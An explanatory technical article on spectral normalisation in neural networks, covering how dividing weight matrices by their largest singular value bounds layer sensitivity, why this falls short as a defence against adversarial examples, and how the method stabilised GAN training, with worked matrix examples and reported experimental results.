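# Spectral normalisation: why it bounds layer sensitivity and where it falls short as a robustness tool

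## Layer sensitivity and how it is measured

Spectral normalisation limits how much a neural network layer's output can change when its input changes. It divides the layer's weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a change in its input. Researchers introduced the technique in 2018 to stabilise the training of generative adversarial networks (pairs of networks that learn to produce realistic images). Others later used it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered by a small amount to make a model err.

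Spectral normalisation is used as a defence because an adversarial change to an image is nearly invisible but flips the classifier's decision, so the layers in between presumably amplify it. This leaves open whether a classifier would be safe from adversarial examples if none of its layers could amplify a change.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, could amplify a change in its input. The bounds went from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth. They wrote that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, though large bounds do not necessarily mean that they exist. *Parseval Networks* (2017) was an early attempt to build a defence on this idea by constraining the weights of each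 layer. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) still describes networks with smaller Lipschitz constants, the standard measure of sensitivity, as "expected to be more robust".

In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) penalised the sensitivity of each layer during training. The provable protection grew at first and then levelled off, while accuracy on ordinary images fell.

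Low sensitivity protects a prediction only in proportion to its margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's final scores by 0.001 makes its output 1,000 times less sensitive to changes in the input, but the scores keep their order, so every adversarial example that worked before still works. The guarantee that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind therefore depends on both sensitivity and margin.

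### Small changes, and small in what sense

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that is close to the original under a chosen distance and that the classifier gets wrong. Which inputs count as adversarial therefore depends on the choice of distance.

Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. Largest-coordinate distance (ℓ∞) is the biggest change to any single coordinate. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/256, a common limit in attack tests, produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73. Changing only one number, by 0.5, produces a change of size 0.5 under both distances, which is smaller than the first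 change under ℓ2 but sixteen times larger under ℓ∞. A robustness claim is therefore incomplete without a stated distance, which for spectral normalisation is ℓ2.

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits became hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, at 0.06 per pixel (root mean square), reduced accuracy to 0% on the models they were made for. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that harmful perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. A useful measure of sensitivity therefore has to find the worst direction, which averaging over many directions will miss.

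### What a layer does to a change

A typical layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix W. It then adds a fixed list b, the bias, and passes each result through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional layers, which are usual in image classifiers, fit the same description because a convolution is a linear operation and can be written as multiplication by a large matrix with many repeated entries.

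Layer sensitivity means how much a layer's output can change for a given change in its input. The Lipschitz constant puts a number on it. For a function f, it is the smallest L such that

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for the length of a vector under the chosen distance. Huster and colleagues describe it loosely as a bound on the slope of f. If L is 3, a change of size 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.3. A function with a constant of at most 1 is 1-Lipschitz, and it never stretches a distance. Because the definition covers every pair of inputs, a single bad pair anywhere sets the constant, even if no real image ever comes near it.

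The bias has no influence on how far a change travels through the linear part of the layer. Add a small change δ to the input and subtract the old result from the new one:

(W(x + δ) + b) − (Wx + b) = Wδ

The b cancels.

ReLU cannot stretch a change either. If two numbers are both positive, ReLU preserves the gap between them, and if both are negative, the gap vanishes. If one is positive and the other negative, the gap shrinks. For example, 2 and −1 are 3 apart, but ReLU turns them into 2 and 0, which are 2 apart. ReLU is therefore 1-Lipschitz, and Huster and colleagues note that this holds under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so a GELU layer can stretch distances a little even if its matrix cannot. The sigmoid, an older S-shaped activation, has a constant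 of only 1/4.

With the bias gone and ReLU harmless, the matrix is the only part of an ordinary ReLU layer that can amplify anything.

### Singular values: a circle becomes an ellipse

A matrix can stretch some directions more than others. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns a pair of numbers (p, q) into (3p, 4p + 5q). If we draw every possible input change of length 1 as an arrow from the same point, the tips form a circle, and W turns that circle into an ellipse. Half the length of the ellipse's long axis is the largest singular value of W, and half the length of its short axis is the smallest. In general, singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks its principal input directions, ordered from largest to smallest. The full set is the matrix's spectrum.

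The textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* works through this very matrix. The method is to multiply the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped) by W, which gives a symmetric matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). This new matrix sends (1, 1) to 45 times itself and (1, −1) to 5 times itself. The square roots of those two factors are the singular values of W:

- √45 ≈ 6.71, along the direction (1, 1)/√2
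- √5 ≈ 2.24, along the direction (1, −1)/√2

Dividing by √2 just scales the directions to length 1. Here is what W does to a change of length 0.1 in each of them and, for comparison, in the two coordinate directions.

| Direction of the change | The change δ | Wδ | Length of Wδ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0.071, 0.071) | (0.212, 0.636) | 0.671 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (0.071, −0.071) | (0.212, −0.071) | 0.224 |
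| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

An attacker who nudges both inputs of this layer together can get a stretch of 6.71. Testing one input at a time would miss this, because each input alone gives a stretch of 5. The eigenvalues of W, which are 3 and 5, also understate the worst case.

Any other change combines the two principal directions. If it has a component a along the first and c along the second, W maps it to a vector of length √(45a² + 5c²). This is at most √45 times the original length, and reaches that maximum only when c is zero. The maximum stretch is the matrix's spectral norm, or largest singular value, and under ℓ2 it is exactly the Lipschitz constant of the linear part of the layer.

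The same formula helps to explain why the MNIST noise had so little effect. For W, the root-mean-square stretch over random directions is 5, not far below the maximum. But if a layer has 1,000 inputs, with one singular value of 6.71 and 999 of 2.24, random noise rarely lines up with the direction of maximum stretch, and its root-mean-square stretch is only about 2.25. An attacker who computes that direction can still achieve a stretch of 6.71. Real networks have many layers with activations between them, so this example only sketches the mechanism and is far from a full account of the experiment.

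A matrix's Lipschitz constant depends on the distance used. Under ℓ∞, the constant of a linear layer is the largest row sum of absolute values, as Huster and colleagues explain. The row sums for W are 3 and 9, so its constant is 9. The change (0.1, 0.1) attains this constant because W maps it to (0.3, 0.9), which increases the largest coordinate from 0.1 to 0.9. Spectral normalisation, which would divide W by 6.71, sets the ℓ2 constant to 1 but doesn't guarantee the same for the ℓ∞ constant.

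With ReLU back after W and no bias, the effect of a change of length 0.1 in the worst direction depends on the starting input. At (1, 1), W produces (3, 9). Both numbers are positive, so the output changes by the full 0.671. At (−1, 2), W produces (−3, 6), ReLU sets the first number to zero, and the output changes by 0.636. At (−1, −1), both of W's outputs are negative, so the layer's output does not change. The layer's Lipschitz constant is still 6.71, because it is the largest stretch over all inputs. A bias can shift an input from one case to another, but it cannot raise the stretch above 6.71.

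### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Two kinds of evidence, of very different strength, can support a claim that a classifier resists adversarial examples. The first comes from attacking the classifier. The tester runs search algorithms, most of which follow the network's gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest), and measures the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This share is called the empirical robust accuracy. A better attack can only lower it, and researchers have usually found one.

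Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. Seven of them owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or too faint to follow, so attacks failed to find adversarial examples that existed. Redesigned attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, was one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that a later evaluation broke all thirteen of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that it examined. Athalye and colleagues point out that defence is harder than attack because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to show that there is none. Faint gradients are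 especially relevant to spectral normalisation, which works by shrinking what passes through a layer.

The second way is to prove that no change to the input within a stated distance, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that such a certificate rules out every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A Lipschitz constant can supply the proof because it limits how fast the scores change, and therefore how far the input must move before another class can overtake the leading one. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof holds at the stated radius.

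For one model and one radius, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified figure and the empirical one, and the gap between them can be wide. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports a mean certified radius of about 0.3 for a defence of eight perceptual hashes, functions that give similar images similar fingerprints. The hashes often withstood attacks much larger than their certified radii. The proofs may have been too cautious or the attacks too weak, and these results don't show which.

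Brau and colleagues insist that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A model may be hard to fool without offering any way to prove it. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers comes with valid certificates by construction, but if its training ignored the margin, the certified radii can be close to zero. This is already a fairly serious objection to the idea that layers that never amplify perturbations make a classifier safe.

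A certificate also doesn't establish whether the prediction is correct. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives the same answer, with the same confidence, to every input. All its predictions would be certified, but it would be useless. They add that an adversarial example can also be certified if it is far enough inside the wrong class. Certified accuracy avoids the first problem by counting only certified inputs that the model classifies correctly. Checking this requires labels, which are available for the test set but not after deployment.

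## Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed dividing each weight matrix W by its largest singular value, σ₁, to hold every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 throughout training. This limit is exact if σ₁ is exact, but in practice the method uses an estimate. The division also changes how the network learns.

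### Proof that the cap is 1

Every matrix W has principal input directions v₁, v₂, …, which are perpendicular unit vectors. W sends each vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, where the output directions u₁, u₂, … are also perpendicular unit vectors. For the example W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), v₁ is (1, 1)/√2, u₁ is (1, 3)/√10 and σ₁ is √45 ≈ 6.708.

Take any change δ in the input and split it along the input directions, so that δ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …. Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖δ‖² = a₁² + a₂² + …. The output directions are perpendicular too, so

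‖Wδ‖² = σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + … ≤ σ₁²(a₁² + a₂² + …) = σ₁²‖δ‖²

The layer can therefore amplify a change in its input by a factor of at most σ₁, and it amplifies the change δ = v₁ by exactly that factor. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the Lipschitz constant of the linear layer Wx + b is σ₁. The same proof covers a convolution, provided that W is the full matrix of the operation, which is much larger than the kernel that the software stores.

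Dividing every entry of W by σ₁ divides every singular value by σ₁, so the largest becomes 1, and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. In the example, the normalised matrix N = W/6.708 has rows (0.447, 0) and (0.596, 0.745), and its singular values are 1 and 1/3. An input change of length 0.1 along (1, 1)/√2 now produces an output change of length 0.1, down from 0.671. Along (1, −1)/√2, an input change of the same length produces an output change of length 0.033.

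ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, so adding it after the matrix gives

‖ReLU(Nx′ + b) − ReLU(Nx + b)‖ ≤ ‖N(x′ − x)‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x‖

and the whole layer is 1-Lipschitz. Its constant can be below 1, since ReLU may cut off the outputs that would have moved most. Activations that can stretch a distance, such as GELU, need a correction of their own. Luo and colleagues describe LipSwish, a version of the smooth activation Swish that includes a division by 1.1, roughly Swish's own Lipschitz constant, to bring it back to 1.

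Normalisation can enlarge weights as well as shrink them. If a matrix has a spectral norm of 0.5, normalising it doubles every weight and makes the layer more sensitive. Dividing only when the norm exceeds 1 would avoid this, but the layer's Lipschitz constant could then be anything up to 1.

### What the division does not change

Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, describes the operation for a layer with a bias as dividing W by σ₁ and leaving b unchanged. Leaving the bias unscaled doesn't affect the cap on the layer's sensitivity, but it changes what the layer computes. If the example layer has the bias (0, −6) and receives the input (1, 1), its output before normalisation is (3, 9) + (0, −6) = (3, 3). After normalisation it is (0.447, 1.342 − 6), and ReLU sets the negative second number to zero, so the layer loses one of its two signals for this input.

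Dividing the bias by 6.708 as well would give (0.447, 0.447), which is the old output scaled down by the same factor. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) states more generally that, in a ReLU network whose biases adjust to the normalisation, spectral normalisation only multiplies a layer's output by 1/σ₁.

Normalising every layer of an already trained ReLU classifier, and rescaling the biases to match, only multiplies all the final scores by the same factor, which stops no adversarial example. If the biases stay the same, the classifier computes something different and is probably less accurate. Any real gain in robustness has to come from training the network with the normalisation in place, so that it learns different weights.

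### Estimating the norm while the weights move

Each training update changes the weights, and so changes σ₁. Computing a full singular value decomposition every time would be slow, since the work grows with m³ for an m × m matrix. Power iteration takes much less computation. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most.

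Miyato and colleagues keep the raw matrix W and one extra vector u for each layer. They start u at random and then do the following at every training update:

1. Compute v = Wᵀu and scale it to length 1. Then compute a new u = Wv and scale that to length 1.
2. Estimate the spectral norm as σ = uᵀWv.
3. Run the network with N = W/σ in place of W.
4. Compute the gradient of the training objective with respect to W, passing it back through the division, and update W.
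5. Keep u for the next update.

A single round of power iteration is enough because u is stored between updates. Each update changes W only slightly, so the previous u is already nearly in the right direction, and the rounds add up over training. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, had used the same shortcut a year earlier and also found one round adequate. On the STL-10 image set, Miyato and colleagues measured almost the same training time with normalisation as without it.

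Here is the estimate for the example matrix, starting from u = (1, 0) and holding W fixed. The last column gives the true spectral norm of W/σ, which should be 1.

| Round | v | u | Estimate σ | True norm after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.342 |
| 2 | (0.781, 0.625) | (0.351, 0.936) | 6.672 | 1.005 |
| 3 | (0.716, 0.698) | (0.320, 0.947) | 6.708 | 1.0001 |

The vector v turns towards v₁ = (0.707, 0.707), the direction of greatest stretch, because each round multiplies its component along v₁ by σ₁² = 45 and its component along v₂ by only σ₂² = 5. The two components start out equal. After one round the first is 9 times the second, and after two it is 81 times the second.

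The estimates approach 6.708 from below because, apart from rounding, the estimate uᵀWv can never exceed σ₁. Since u is Wv scaled to length 1, uᵀWv equals the length of Wv, and multiplying a vector of length 1 by W can't produce a vector longer than σ₁. An unfinished estimate is therefore too small, and dividing by it leaves the layer with a norm slightly above the intended limit of 1.

According to Luo and colleagues, each round multiplies the error by σ₂/σ₁, which would shrink it by a factor of 3 here. The errors in the table fall faster, by a factor of 47 and then 80. But convergence depends heavily on the gap between the top two singular values. If σ₂ were 99% of σ₁, a round would improve the ratio of the two components by only 2%.

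In exact arithmetic, the method fails if its starting vector is perpendicular to the output direction it needs to find. For example, starting from u = (3, −1)/√10, the second output direction of W, it returns √5 ≈ 2.236 in every round and never finds the larger singular value. Miyato and colleagues point out that a random start has probability zero of being exactly perpendicular.

Most users get the algorithm from a library. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.parametrizations.spectral_norm* runs one round by default each time the program accesses the weight. It also runs 15 rounds at set-up so that the first estimate is reasonable, according to a copy of the source code hosted by Android.

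### The gradient through the division

The network runs on N, but training updates W. A small change dW in the raw matrix affects N = W/σ₁ twice, once through the numerator and once through σ₁, which moves by u₁ᵀ(dW)v₁. Let J be the quantity that training raises (for a classifier, the negative of its error), and let G be the gradient of J with respect to N. Combining the two effects gives the formula that Miyato and colleagues derive:

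gradient of J with respect to W = (1/σ₁) · (G − λ u₁v₁ᵀ)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix u₁v₁ᵀ is the i-th entry of u₁ times the j-th entry of v₁. This matrix represents the top singular direction on its own. The number λ is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and N. Equivalently, it is how fast J would rise, averaged over the current training batch, if the outputs of N were scaled up.

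When λ is positive, the extra term counteracts growth in the top singular direction. Miyato and colleagues interpret it as a penalty whose strength adapts to the data, and argue that it keeps a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. A classifier that already gets most of its training images right will usually have a positive λ, because larger scores reduce its error further. But λ can also be negative, in which case the term strengthens the top direction, so the formula alone does not guarantee a more even spectrum.

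A small case shows the size of the effect. Let the example layer receive the input (1, 0), and suppose that J rises at rate 1 with the layer's second output and does not depend on the first. Then G has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so without the extra term training would raise only the entry 4 in W. The second output of N is 0.596, which makes λ = 0.596. The matrix in the brackets becomes

G − λ u₁v₁ᵀ = rows (−0.133, −0.133) and (0.6, −0.4)

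Training still raises the entry 4, but now lowers all the others to compensate, including the zero in the top right corner. The push on the largest singular value, measured before the division by σ₁, drops from 0.671 to 0.075.

Multiplying this matrix by W entry by entry and adding up the results gives −0.4 + 0 + 2.4 − 2.0 = 0, so the gradient has no component along W. This holds for any layer and any data because W and 2W produce the same N, so scaling up all the weights together cannot raise J. Normalisation therefore prevents a classifier from lowering its training error by scaling up its weights, which would raise its sensitivity along with its scores.

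The gradient is zero when G is a multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ. The only change to N that would still reduce the loss is then to stretch it further along its top singular direction, and dividing by the largest singular value cancels that stretch.

#### The factor 1/σ₁ and the learning rate

The factor 1/σ₁ in front of the bracket makes the effective learning rate depend on the norm of W. If W doubles, N stays the same but the gradient halves. Since W is also twice as large, a plain gradient step moves N only a quarter as far as before.

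Researchers have separated this effect from the cap in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* compares spectral normalisation with two methods that leave the network unnormalised and only adjust the optimiser as normalisation would have. These methods performed at least as well as spectral normalisation. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also recovered the performance of spectral normalisation by moving the spectral norm into the update step of Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

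Neither of these substitutes caps any layer's sensitivity. If training improves after spectral normalisation is added, that is therefore weak evidence that lower sensitivity caused the improvement. The experiments were in reinforcement learning, and lower sensitivity may contribute more or less in image classifiers, but someone testing a robustness claim could run the same kind of control.

An implementation can also drop the extra term and keep the cap. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) blocks the gradient at the spectral norm, so training treats σ₁ as a constant. In the small case above, the gradient would then be G/6.708, and training would raise only the entry 4. The network still runs on a normalised matrix, so its sensitivity has the same limit at every step. But it can learn something different under that limit, so this detail is worth checking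 when two implementations of "spectral normalisation" give different results.

### Other targets, learned scales and penalties

The cap can be any positive constant c, since using cW/σ₁ gives a layer with a Lipschitz constant of exactly c. Miyato and colleagues describe this constant as the method's only setting and report that the method worked well without tuning it. Some designs need a c in a particular range. Luo and colleagues explain that a layer of the form x + g(x) is certain to be invertible if g has a Lipschitz constant below 1, so invertible networks built from such layers need a c below 1.

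A lower target does not necessarily make a network more robust, because rescaling the scores gives no protection by itself. The target has its effect through training, because the usual training error depends on the absolute size of the scores. With a very low target, a network can't produce large score differences, however well it separates the classes.

A second option is to learn the scale during training. The layer then uses γW/σ₁, where γ is the learned scale, and its Lipschitz constant is |γ|. Miyato and colleagues tried this and acknowledge that it "compromises the 1-Lipschitz constraint", so they relied on a separate penalty on the network's gradients to control sensitivity. If γ reaches 6.708 in the example, the layer is back to the original W, and the division has not reduced its sensitivity. The layer's Lipschitz constant is capped only if γ is bounded, for instance by resetting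 it to 1 whenever it goes above 1.

Learned scales are easy to overlook because they often belong to a different component. Batch normalisation and layer normalisation, which standardise a layer's outputs, usually include one. Miyato and colleagues removed such multipliers from the normalisation methods they compared with their own, so that those methods would not openly violate the Lipschitz condition. Checking a robustness claim about a "spectrally normalised" network therefore includes looking for any multiplier that comes after the division.

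The third option is a penalty on the norm, with no division at all. This is the method of Yoshida and Miyato, and it came first. They add

(s/2) · (σ₁² of layer 1 + σ₁² of layer 2 + …)

to the training error, with a strength s of 0.01 in their experiments. The gradient of this penalty for one layer is s · σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, which involves the same top-direction matrix as before. But here the weight on it is sσ₁, which depends only on the matrix, whereas λ depends on the data.

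Applying only the penalty to the example matrix, with plain gradient steps and a learning rate of 0.1, shrinks σ₁ by 0.1% per step and leaves σ₂ unchanged. After about 1,100 steps, σ₁ has fallen from 6.71 to 2.24 and equals σ₂. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, shrinks both singular values at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1.

| Treatment of W | Largest singular value | Smallest singular value |
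|---|---|---|
| None | 6.71 | 2.24 |
| Division by σ₁ | 1 | 0.33 |
| Division with target 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Division with a learned scale γ > 0 | γ | γ/3 |
| Spectral norm penalty, after about 1,100 steps | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Weight decay, stopped at the same largest value | 2.24 | 0.75 |

The penalty and weight decay rows leave out the training data, which would pull the weights in other directions, but Yoshida and Miyato found the same pattern in trained networks. In DenseNet, an image classifier, weight decay lowered the singular values but left a few dominant, while the spectral norm penalty produced a flat spectrum. Dividing by the largest singular value is closer to weight decay, since it rescales the spectrum without changing its shape, which only training can do afterwards.

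The main contrast Miyato and colleagues draw between their method and a penalty is that theirs sets the norm to a chosen value. With a penalty, each layer's norm settles where the penalty and the data loss balance, so it can differ from layer to layer. One can still measure the norms after training and derive a guarantee from them, but cannot promise a particular constant in advance. A penalty does allow a layer to be more sensitive than its neighbours if it needs to be, although its larger norm increases the penalty.

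Yoshida and Miyato tested how the penalty affects accuracy on ordinary unseen images, comparing it with weight decay, adversarial training and no regularisation on four combinations of network and dataset. With training batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy on all four. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100, for example, it reached 69.7%, against 67.1% for weight decay and 63.9% without regularisation. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly ahead on two of the four. They also found that the gap between training and test accuracy widened as the error became more sensitive to small changes in the test images. They did not attack the trained networks, so their results support the penalty as an aid to generalisation but don't show whether it helps against adversarial examples.

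## Stabilising GAN training, the purpose the method was built for

Miyato and colleagues designed spectral normalisation for the discriminator, one of the two networks in a generative adversarial network (GAN). Their experiments did not involve adversarial examples.

In a GAN, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The discriminator D takes an image, which may come from the training set or from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) set the two against each other in a game over a single quantity:

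V(G, D) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs z

Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise V and updating the generator to lower it. Let q(x) be the probability density of real images and p(x) that of generated ones. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D*(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + p(x)). In the ideal version of the game, p ends up equal to q and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. This outcome is not guaranteed with neural networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that V is neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence conditions do not hold.

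The generator receives no real images and learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change a generated image so that the discriminator rates it as more likely to be real. A very accurate discriminator can therefore be useless for training if this gradient is uninformative.

### Gradients from an unrestricted discriminator

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained how a perfect discriminator can stop a generator from learning. A generator with fewer random inputs than pixels can only produce a thin subset of all possible images, and real images seem to occupy a thin subset too. Unless the two subsets happen to line up exactly, their overlap is negligible and some discriminator separates them perfectly. It outputs 1 at and near almost every real image and 0 at and near almost every generated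 one, so its gradient at those images is zero and the generator stops learning.

A nearly perfect discriminator is almost as bad. If its values and slopes are within ε of the perfect one, the generator's gradient is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M limits how strongly the generated images change with the generator's weights. For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0101M. Such discriminators are also easy to train. When Arjovsky and Bottou froze a partly trained generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch, the discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates.

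The usual fix is to train the generator to minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. According to *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), this reduces the vanishing gradients but makes training more unstable.

A one-dimensional example shows how the same discriminator can cause both problems. Suppose each "image" is a single number. Real images are normally distributed around 1 and generated ones around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The discriminator D is the sigmoid of a raw score f. The best score is f(x) = log q(x) − log p(x) = 200x, where q and p are the densities of real and generated images. The table gives the size of the gradient that reaches a generated image at x = −1. The second row is for the best score when f must be 1-Lipschitz.

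| Score | D at x = −1 | Gradient, original objective | Gradient, alternative objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 200x | e⁻²⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁴ | 200 |
| f(x) = x | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the slope of the unrestricted score grows to 20,000, while the second row stays the same. Miyato and colleagues point out that, in general, the slope of the best score can be unbounded or impossible to compute, so they search only among discriminators whose score has a limited Lipschitz constant. The limit doesn't completely rule out vanishing gradients, since a discriminator that gives every image the same score is also 1-Lipschitz. But it stops training from pushing the scores of nearby real and generated images ever further apart.

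### Earlier remedies and the rank-one problem

According to *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed adding noise to both the real and the generated images so that the two sets overlap. Other researchers restricted the discriminator instead.

The gradient penalty, introduced in 2017 with a method called WGAN-GP, adds a term to the training objective that pushes the length of the discriminator's gradient towards 1 at random points on the lines between real and generated images. Miyato and colleagues concede that this constrains the whole discriminator directly rather than layer by layer, but they object that it acts only at the sampled points, which move as the generator changes. The penalty also requires an extra forward and backward pass.

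Weight normalisation works on the matrices, like spectral normalisation, but scales each row of W to length 1. The squares of all the entries then add up to the number of rows. For any matrix, that sum also equals the sum of the squared singular values, so weight normalisation gives each layer a fixed budget to divide among its directions. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a budget of 100. If it spends more on its top direction, less is left for the other 99:

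| Largest singular value | Each of the other 99, if equal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The matrix in the last row has rank one, so it reduces its whole input to a single number. It is also the matrix with which the layer can respond most strongly to a change in its input. A discriminator has to respond strongly to whatever separates real from generated images, so training under a fixed budget tends to weaken its response in other directions. The generator then gets feedback on only a few features and learns to match real images only in those.

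Weight clipping, introduced with the Wasserstein GAN in 2017, limits every weight to between −c and c. It has the same flaw, because a matrix within these limits can scale an input most when it keeps only one direction. With c = 0.01, a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries all equal 0.01 scales one direction by 1 and maps the other 99 to zero. Flipping some signs so that the rows become perpendicular preserves all 100 directions but scales each by only 0.1.

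Spectral normalisation fixes only a layer's largest singular value, so the layer can keep its other directions at full strength without weakening the first. Miyato and colleagues give this as their main reason for normalising by the largest singular value rather than by the sum of the squared singular values.

The argument shows only that spectral normalisation permits a broad spectrum of singular values, so "Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" also reports the spectra of trained discriminators. In the first five layers, weight clipping and weight normalisation concentrated the spectrum on a few directions, while spectral normalisation left it much broader. Each discriminator came from the run with the best image quality for its method, so differences in optimiser settings may account for part of the contrast.

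### The 2018 experiments

Miyato and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with seven other ways of regularising the discriminator on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, whose images are larger and more diverse. They used six settings of the Adam optimiser. Settings A to C came from earlier work and had learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002, while D to F used 0.001 with different momentum parameters. Each run lasted 100,000 generator updates unless otherwise stated.

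They used two measures of image quality, both based on a trained image classifier called Inception. The inception score is high if the classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of the classifier's internal features between real and generated images, so lower is better. These are the results for each method at its best setting, all with the same convolutional network:

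| Method | Inception score, CIFAR-10 | Inception score, STL-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | FID, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 11.24 | 26.08 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 7.57 | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty, standard objective | 6.93 | – | 37.7 | – |
| Gradient penalty, WGAN-GP | 6.68 | 8.42 | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Batch normalisation | 6.27 | – | 56.3 | – |
| Layer normalisation | 7.19 | 7.61 | 33.9 | 75.6 |
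| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 7.16 | 34.7 | 73.4 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 | 8.56 | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 8.28 | 29.3 | 53.1 |

Spectral normalisation clearly beat weight clipping and weight normalisation on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, as expected given that those two methods push weight matrices towards low rank. It was also less sensitive to the optimiser's settings. At the highest learning rate tested (settings D to F), WGAN-GP failed to train good GANs on either dataset, while spectral normalisation held up fairly well. When the discriminator was updated more times per generator update, weight normalisation produced worse images and spectral normalisation did not.

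On CIFAR-10, training took 10 to 20% longer than with weight normalisation, but much less time than with WGAN-GP.

The largest test used ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of about 1,300 images each, at 128 × 128 pixels. GANs without normalisation, and those with layer normalisation, collapsed at the start of training. GANs with spectral normalisation kept improving over 450,000 generator updates and reached an inception score of 21.1. Their images within each class were also more varied than those from AC-GAN, an earlier method, with a similarity of 0.101 against about 0.25. The researchers believed they were the first to get decent ImageNet pictures from a single generator and discriminator.

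#### Orthonormal regularisation

Orthonormal regularisation, the closest competitor, pushes every singular value towards 1 by adding the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I, to the objective. It tied with spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and had a better inception score and FID on STL-10. With twice as many updates, the inception scores were nearly equal, at 8.67 for orthonormal regularisation and 8.69 for spectral normalisation, but orthonormal regularisation still had the better FID, at 44.2 against 47.5.

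When both methods used a deeper network (a ResNet) and a different objective (the hinge loss), spectral normalisation outperformed the orthonormal GAN on both STL-10 and ImageNet. On STL-10, its FID was 40.1, compared with 42.4 for the orthonormal GAN. On ImageNet, the orthonormal GAN stopped improving after about 20,000 updates.

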